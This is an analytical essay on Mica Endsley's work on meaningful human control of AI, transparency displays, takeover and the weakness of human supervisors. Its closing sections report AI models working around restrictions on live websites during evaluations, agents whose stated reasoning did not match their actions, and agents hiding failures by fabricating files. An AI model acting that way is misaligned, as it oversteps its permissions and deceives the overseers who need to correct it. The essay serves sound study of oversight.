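Endsley writes that people must have "meaningful control" over AI systems, which includes being able to maintain situation awareness while overseeing the AI and to correct it in time. Each ability is of little use without the other. The commanders who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship could presumably have called them back, but they did not know that the intelligence was false.

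Philosophers use the phrase for a related purpose, to work out when a person can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. Endsley cites work in that tradition by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, but she leaves responsibility out of her own definition.

To give people this control, Endsley wants designers to divide the work so that people keep a meaningful part of it and stay expert at it. She thinks a good display is not enough, because someone who relies on the AI may be looking elsewhere when it fails. Her recommendation follows from her laboratory work with Kiris, which suggested that people lose awareness when they only watch. Dividing the work this way means that the AI saves less labour than it was supposed to.

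She also wants AI to recognise when a situation is beyond its abilities and ask for help, and handovers to give the person time to rebuild their awareness. The second requirement depends on the first, because a system that recognises its limits late leaves little time for a handover. The first is hard to meet because a system that confidently misreads a situation is unlikely to ask for help when it most needs it. Her committee's 2021 report listed as a research question whether an AI system could know its own limitations well enough to improve handovers.

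A person who takes over from the AI must still be able to do the job. Endsley wants people trained in the manual skills as well as in working with the AI, with refresher courses when the AI changes. She acknowledged that there had been relatively little research on how AI affects the skills people need.

Finally, she wants developers to test the AI and its users together under realistic conditions before deployment. The tests should measure users' awareness and trust as well as usability, and look for changes in behaviour that the AI causes. Because a learned system can change, she wants developers to repeat the tests before deploying each new version. This would be a heavy burden for a company that updates its software every few weeks.

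The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association, has proposed a stricter version of this test. Its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* would require developers of safety-critical AI to demonstrate that operators can detect the system's failures and take over safely in the time available, even when distracted or inattentive. The statement names no authors, so it is unclear how much of it Endsley wrote, but it cites her article on the ironies and shares its passage on bias almost word for word. HFES also says developers should be liable for how their systems perform, because users often cannot know a system's limits. It would allow AI to operate without a human operator if the AI passed a certification process showing that it was at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired people. Cummings made a similar proposal for weapons.

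The National Academies committee accepted that when AI works too fast, or handles too much data, for people to manage it directly, a human on the loop can't be expected to step in before an error happens. The person may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves. Whether this counts as meaningful control under Endsley's definition depends on what "in time" means. If an AI system sorts millions of messages, a person who notices a mistake and stops it from recurring has probably acted in time. If the system fires missiles, stopping it after the first mistake may be too late.

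### Three kinds of awareness

In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley divides the awareness that people need when working with AI into three kinds. Taskwork awareness covers the job and its surroundings. Agent awareness covers the AI, including how well it is working and whether it can handle what is coming. Teamwork awareness covers who is doing what and how their work fits together. These categories develop her 2015 account of shared situation awareness, with more attention to the state of the AI.

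A car display can support all three kinds of awareness. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe an experimental display that showed drivers when the autonomous mode was available, what the car detected, what it was doing and why. Suppose a car with a similar display is driving itself along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and roadworks 600 metres ahead have closed its lane. For taskwork awareness, the display shows the closed lane and a lorry that is predicted to pull across in front of the car. For agent awareness, it shows that the car cannot follow the temporary lane markings. For teamwork awareness, it shows that the car is still steering, that the driver must take over before the roadworks, and how many seconds are left.

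The driver has 20 seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel. If the car recognises the roadworks only 60 metres away, the driver has two seconds with the same display. If the car does not detect them at all, it will not prompt the driver to take over. The display may still help a driver who is looking at both it and the road, because it will show an open lane where cones are visible through the windscreen.

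This kind of live display provides what Endsley and her committee call transparency. They distinguish it from explainability, which means explaining, usually afterwards, why the system reached a result. In the roadworks case, the driver might learn from an explanation that evening that the car's training data had too few examples of yellow temporary markings.

Endsley prefers transparency for fast work such as driving or flying, because people have no time to study an explanation while the situation is changing. A live display can also show what the AI is able to do now, even if an update has made the user's mental model out of date. She still wants explanations, because they help people build a better mental model for next time. But the National Academies committee cites studies suggesting that explanations, even ones with no meaningful new information, can make people rely on a system too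 much.

The committee also reported an objection to live transparency. Some argue that people in demanding military work are too overloaded to review an AI system's performance as it happens, so they have to learn what they need in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. The committee left the matter for further research.

### Does transparency help people take over?

Endsley wrote in 2023 that "two extensive meta-analyses" had found significant benefits from transparency in reducing the out-of-the-loop problem and improving awareness and trust. One is the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, which examined 17 experiments and did not cover trust. It is not a meta-analysis, because the experiments reported their statistics too differently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. The other is a 2022 textbook by Wickens and colleagues. According to the National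 Academies committee, Wickens's review of 15 studies found significant support for transparency as a remedy for out-of-the-loop problems, but the committee does not say how large the benefit was.

In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), an AI agent made recommendations that people could accept or reject. When the display added the agent's reasoning, people accepted correct recommendations 11 per cent more often and rejected wrong ones 12 per cent more often. Adding information about uncertainty brought further gains of 2 and 14 per cent, respectively.

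However, judging a recommendation is quite different from taking over a moving car. In six of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe's review, people judged proposals, and in six more they only monitored the automation. Both studies of self-driving vehicles were in the monitoring group, so neither required anyone to take the wheel. In the remaining five, people supervised automation and had to intervene when necessary, which is closest to Endsley's concern. Transparency tended to help in these five, improving awareness, reducing workload and speeding up responses in some of them. Most of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts.

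Skraaning and Jamieson, the critics of the lumberjack effect, ran one of the supervision studies with licensed nuclear operators. When they made the automation of individual components more transparent, operators responded faster and noticed more deviations in the plant. When a single automated agent ran the whole plant, displaying its activities did not help, and operators noticed fewer deviations. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not easily monitor both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. This is awkward for Endsley, because an agent that runs a whole plant resembles advanced AI much more than a component controller does.

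Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, which covered ten studies, could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. With so few studies, that is weak evidence that transparency has no effect. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. This suggests that better awareness helps performance, but it does not establish that any particular display will produce enough awareness for somebody to take over.

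More recent experiments suggest that the content of the display matters. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports on 131 students who chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75 per cent of the time. A more transparent display made them faster and more accurate, and they found the work easier. Telling them whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident brought no overall benefit. When the rating was lower, they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good. Endsley wants AI systems to display their confidence, but this experiment suggests that a simple rating may add little.

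The same paper describes two earlier experiments in which transparency helped people accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice. In a third, people with the more transparent display rejected bad advice less often. This result is the reverse of Mercado's and more worrying for human oversight, which depends on catching the machine's mistakes.

There is little direct evidence on takeover. The National Academies committee cites one study, by Kunze and colleagues (2019), in which people took over from automation more successfully when the display showed how uncertain the automation was, although their workload also rose. Time pressure may limit such gains. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uninhabited vehicle to use, more time in either case than the Patriot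 operators had. They used the advice less accurately under the shorter limit, and transparency improved their accuracy but did not offset the effect of the time pressure.

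## Capable AI and the arguments of AI safety

In 2024 Endsley called herself "a cautious optimist about the future" of AI in an interview for *Five AI paradoxes*, from the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which regulates offshore safety. She was relaxed about low-risk uses, because people can live with a bad film recommendation, but said that with safety-critical technology "we're a long way from being able to trust AI". She gave the same two reasons as in her article on the ironies of AI, that AI is not very intelligent and that people are poor at monitoring it.

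The accidents she mentioned, neither of which involved machine learning, support the second reason better than the first. She said workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the site of the 2010 disaster, had trouble seeing and understanding the automated systems. She also criticised Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system pushed the nose down in error, and the pilots lacked adequate training in turning it off.

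The latest article under Endsley's own name appears to be Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), published on 30 May 2025. In *Human factors and ergonomics*, they answered two critics who had described their profession as fading. Endsley and Sasangohar accused Tesla of fielding poorly implemented automation and contrasted it with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. They wrote that Waymo had skipped partial automation and concentrated on full automation because of the human factors problems. So Endsley does not object to removing the driver if the car is good enough, which fits her 2018 condition that autonomous vehicles must first outperform human drivers.

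HFES has kept closer to her older wording. An undated HFES slide, *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, lists her email address as the contact and repeats that AI is "still not that intelligent". *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), HFES's statement of 5 March, cites her article on the ironies and calls AI "still not sufficiently intelligent" to perform reliably where lives are at stake. In it, HFES urges Congress to prohibit AI in defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transport unless it has safeguards and has passed careful testing. The statement does not name Endsley as an author. The National Academies' *Trust and Transparency in Human-AI Teams* (2026) listed her as a speaker at a webinar on 29 September.

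### Is AI "still not that intelligent"?

The phrase is out of date as a general description of AI. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) announced in October that OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. No proof existed for the models to copy, so they did more than rephrase their training data. Endsley could reply, as she did about Go, that mathematics is a tightly constrained problem. It also has an unusual safeguard, since proofs can be written in a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published a version of its proof in one such language, Lean, so nobody has to stay alert for a mistake in the argument.

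Roads have no such checker, and Endsley had said that AI would struggle with unusual situations on the road. Yet Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to a company analysis that Fortune covered in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The cars therefore meet Endsley's own condition for driving themselves, at least on the kinds of road where they drove those miles.

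On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

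A self-driving car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still misread a road closure that most drivers would understand. Crash figures are the better guide to whether the cars should be on the road, since they include the results of every kind of mistake, but the misread closure is more useful for predicting where the cars will go wrong next. Nobody in a driver's seat corrected these mistakes. The state and the company stepped in afterwards to prevent repeats, which was soon enough here because nobody had been hurt.

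Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found similar unevenness in general-purpose models. They gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates also compound over a long task. If a system gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has an 86 per cent chance of completing five steps without a mistake and a 54 per cent chance of completing twenty.

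Most of the wrong answers on the exam came from errors in visual perception. Someone who has watched a system prove theorems would not normally expect it to misread a simple picture, so its successes leave users with a poor mental model of where it fails.

Endsley's premise still holds in a narrower form. Very capable systems still fail in places their users do not expect, and in some work one such failure can kill people. Whether that rules out full autonomy depends on the job. Waymo's record makes city driving a much stronger candidate for full autonomy than tasks for which nobody has comparable figures.

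### Better AI and weaker supervision

Endsley's finding about human supervisors does not need AI to be unintelligent, and the automation conundrum makes it more pressing as AI improves.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that as AI takes over more of the thinking, the person reviewing it has less first-hand command of the work and so is less able to catch its mistakes. The article cites GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions on which experts with PhDs answer about 65 per cent correctly. The strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39 per cent in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94 per cent.

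The exam figures suggest that AI may do work its supervisor cannot judge, a problem that Endsley's early experiments did not include. An exam does not test supervision, however, and people can often check an answer they could not have produced. Endsley's students could see whether a box had reached the centre of the screen. The 747 pilot could probably have dealt with the failing engine after learning of it. When a supervisor cannot judge the AI's work, keeping the supervisor attentive is not enough.

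### If people supervise badly, why rely on them?

Critics can use Endsley's evidence against her. If people are bad at supervising automation, requiring a person to oversee AI may add little safety while persuading everyone else that someone is watching.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make many of the same points about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers and code. They summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to supervise it while doing their own work. The agent keeps asking for approval, and after a while the user stops reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

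They also argue that people who delegate work lose the skill to judge it. Their evidence is uneven. It includes an observational study of doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy, but also personal accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot, a task very different from supervising an agent.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, adds fieldwork from a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own routine tasks. (Samir Passi co-wrote both works, so they are not independent.) In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed,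 so the answer fell within the range the team had set as correct.

The team discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps, which they did because the exercise was meant to find faults. An ordinary user with a plausible number and a deadline might not have checked, and checking can take a long time. In another test that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

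Neither work concludes that people should give up on oversight. Passi and Singh say oversight requires enough knowledge of the system, a sufficient view of what it is doing, real control over it and the chance to intervene in time. This is close to Endsley's idea of meaningful control. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is no help to a user who cannot tell when to press it. They assign more of the responsibility to companies than to users. They say developers should let users trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it. Organisations that deploy agents should give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, and should secure access to its records before anything goes wrong.

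Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This resembles Endsley's preference for machines that criticise a person's plan. They also suggest that people regularly do the job without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks, and that whoever checks the agent's work should not benefit from approving it.

Mitchell and colleagues' most useful proposal may be to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. This would directly measure *m*, the chance that a supervisor misses or mishandles a fault, which people writing safety cases otherwise have to guess. An overseer who misses 15 of 50 planted errors has an *m* of about 0.3 for errors of that kind. Overseers might also keep looking if they had errors to find. However, the method is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and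 colleagues acknowledge, and overseers may learn to spot the planted errors instead of real ones. It also cannot cover unforeseen faults, because somebody has to think of an error to plant it.

Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, made a similar case against relying on passive supervisors in aviation, in a speech to an industry conference reported by Aerospace America (2026). "Human operators are poor monitors," she said, citing a report from 1951. US rules make the pilot in command responsible for the flight however much of it the automation controls, so a pilot who delegates authority to the automation may still have to answer for its decisions.

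However, she does not think pilots are the weak part of the system. Technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights, and crews usually deal with them quietly, but accident statistics leave these successes out. The figure does not show that pilots would catch an AI system's mistakes, because a malfunction is often easier to recognise than a wrong decision by a computer. Although people who only watch an aircraft fly are not good at handling trouble, the figure still suggests that people who are busy flying one can be.

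### What a redesign would have to show

Endsley relies on that distinction to answer the objection, arguing that designers should divide the work differently. In the Norwegian interview, she said that problems start when AI decides automatically and that AI is most effective when it supports people. Pritchett wants much the same, including automation that explains its strategy and asks for help as it nears its limits.

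To meet the objection, Endsley would have to show that a new design makes the person and the machine together better than the machine alone. Showing that it makes supervisors better would not be enough. Emilie Roth, a cognitive engineer, set this standard in an HFES keynote talk, *Human Factors Considerations for Enhancing Joint Human-AI Performance*, which HFES's *Abstracts and Speaker Biographies* (2026) dates to 17 April. She noted that adding a person to a decision sometimes makes the result worse.

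The standard becomes harder to meet as AI improves. Keep *m* as before, and let *e* be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong and *w* the chance that the supervisor replaces a correct decision with a wrong one. Alone, the machine is wrong at a rate of *e*. With the supervisor, the rate is

*e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

The supervisor therefore reduces errors only if *w* is less than *e* × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *e*).

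In a hypothetical case, *m* is 0.4 and the machine gets one decision in ten wrong. The supervisor then helps as long as they spoil fewer than about one in 15 of the machine's correct decisions. If the machine gets only one decision in a thousand wrong, the limit falls to about one in 1,700. If inattention has also raised *m* to 0.9, the limit falls to about one in 10,000.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Stopping a driverless car for no reason causes a delay, but missing a real fault may cause a death. A supervisor can therefore be worth having even if they increase the total number of mistakes, but this has to be established for each job.

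*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how heavy their mental load is and whether the system recovers. An awareness score could not replace these measures. Endsley and Sasangohar cite her meta-analysis of 243 studies, which found an average correlation of 0.46 between objective measures of awareness and performance. That correlation is substantial, but it means awareness explains only about 21% of the variation in performance.

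A convincing test would also need experienced people and failures rare enough to surprise them. Experiments on transparency mainly compare one display with another, so they leave open whether a person and machine together do better than the machine alone.

Redesign also has a drawback. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that developers may have to reduce an AI system's speed or scope to what people can supervise, and that this removes some of the reason for using it. An employer who buys an agent to save time, for example, may not want one that makes its users stop and think.

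### Systems that pursue the wrong goal

Researchers in AI safety share Endsley's worry about errors that nobody catches. Many also fear that a capable system could pursue goals its developers did not intend, or do work its overseers cannot understand well enough to correct. Endsley does not compare her views with theirs in the works described above, and might draw the comparison differently.

Endsley is concerned about brittleness, opacity, bias and over-trust. None of these failures involves a machine that works against its operator on purpose. Even when automation resists a go-around, it does so because it has not received the pilot's new plan, and shared situation awareness is a good remedy for that kind of conflict.

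In October, Anthropic (2026) described a different kind of failure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, the model ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

Claude may simply have pursued its assigned task too persistently, so this does not establish that it had goals of its own. But brittleness does not describe the behaviour well, because a brittle system breaks down when it meets an obstacle and Claude found a way past. Endsley wants AI to recognise the limits of its abilities, but it would also need to recognise what it is not permitted to do, because getting round a restriction may be within its abilities.

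Some of Endsley's remedies, such as testing a system thoroughly before release, giving it a safe state to fall back on and letting somebody stop it, help whether the system is confused or determined. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Endsley's 2015 suggestion of confining a machine to a small area works in the same way. Confinement has the advantage of working even if nobody notices the mistake.

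Endsley's displays are less dependable if the AI itself supplies the account of what it is doing and why. That account may be false, and better graphics would not correct it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and other research in which agents hid failures by, for example, fabricating files.

Endsley has a partial answer, which is to show people the raw data that the AI is using so that they can judge its limits and biases themselves. The National Academies credit this idea to her and Wickens. For an agent, the equivalent is a log of its actions made by separate software. Mitchell and colleagues want auditors to compare this log with the agent's own summary.

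But a person can't read such logs all day if a trivia question produces 7,230 words. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), on military AI, argues that people could oversee agents only through another AI system that interprets what the agents are doing. The paper leaves open whether that would be enough. People would also need grounds for trusting the second system.

Over-trust, one of Endsley's concerns, may also help produce the systems that safety researchers fear. Developers commonly train AI on people's approval of its output. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired overseers may approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, so training could reward an agent for poor work that is easy to approve. They do not show that this has happened. If alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, depends on human approval, careless supervision can weaken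 it. Mitchell and colleagues raise this risk in answer to people who expect alignment to make close oversight unnecessary.

Endsley's remedies assume that the machine's reports are honest, even if mistaken. When their honesty is in doubt, overseers need evidence that the machine did not produce and cannot alter. Mathematicians can get such evidence from Lean, which checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. Pilots can get it by looking out of the window, but someone supervising an agent working through thousands of files often has no comparable source.
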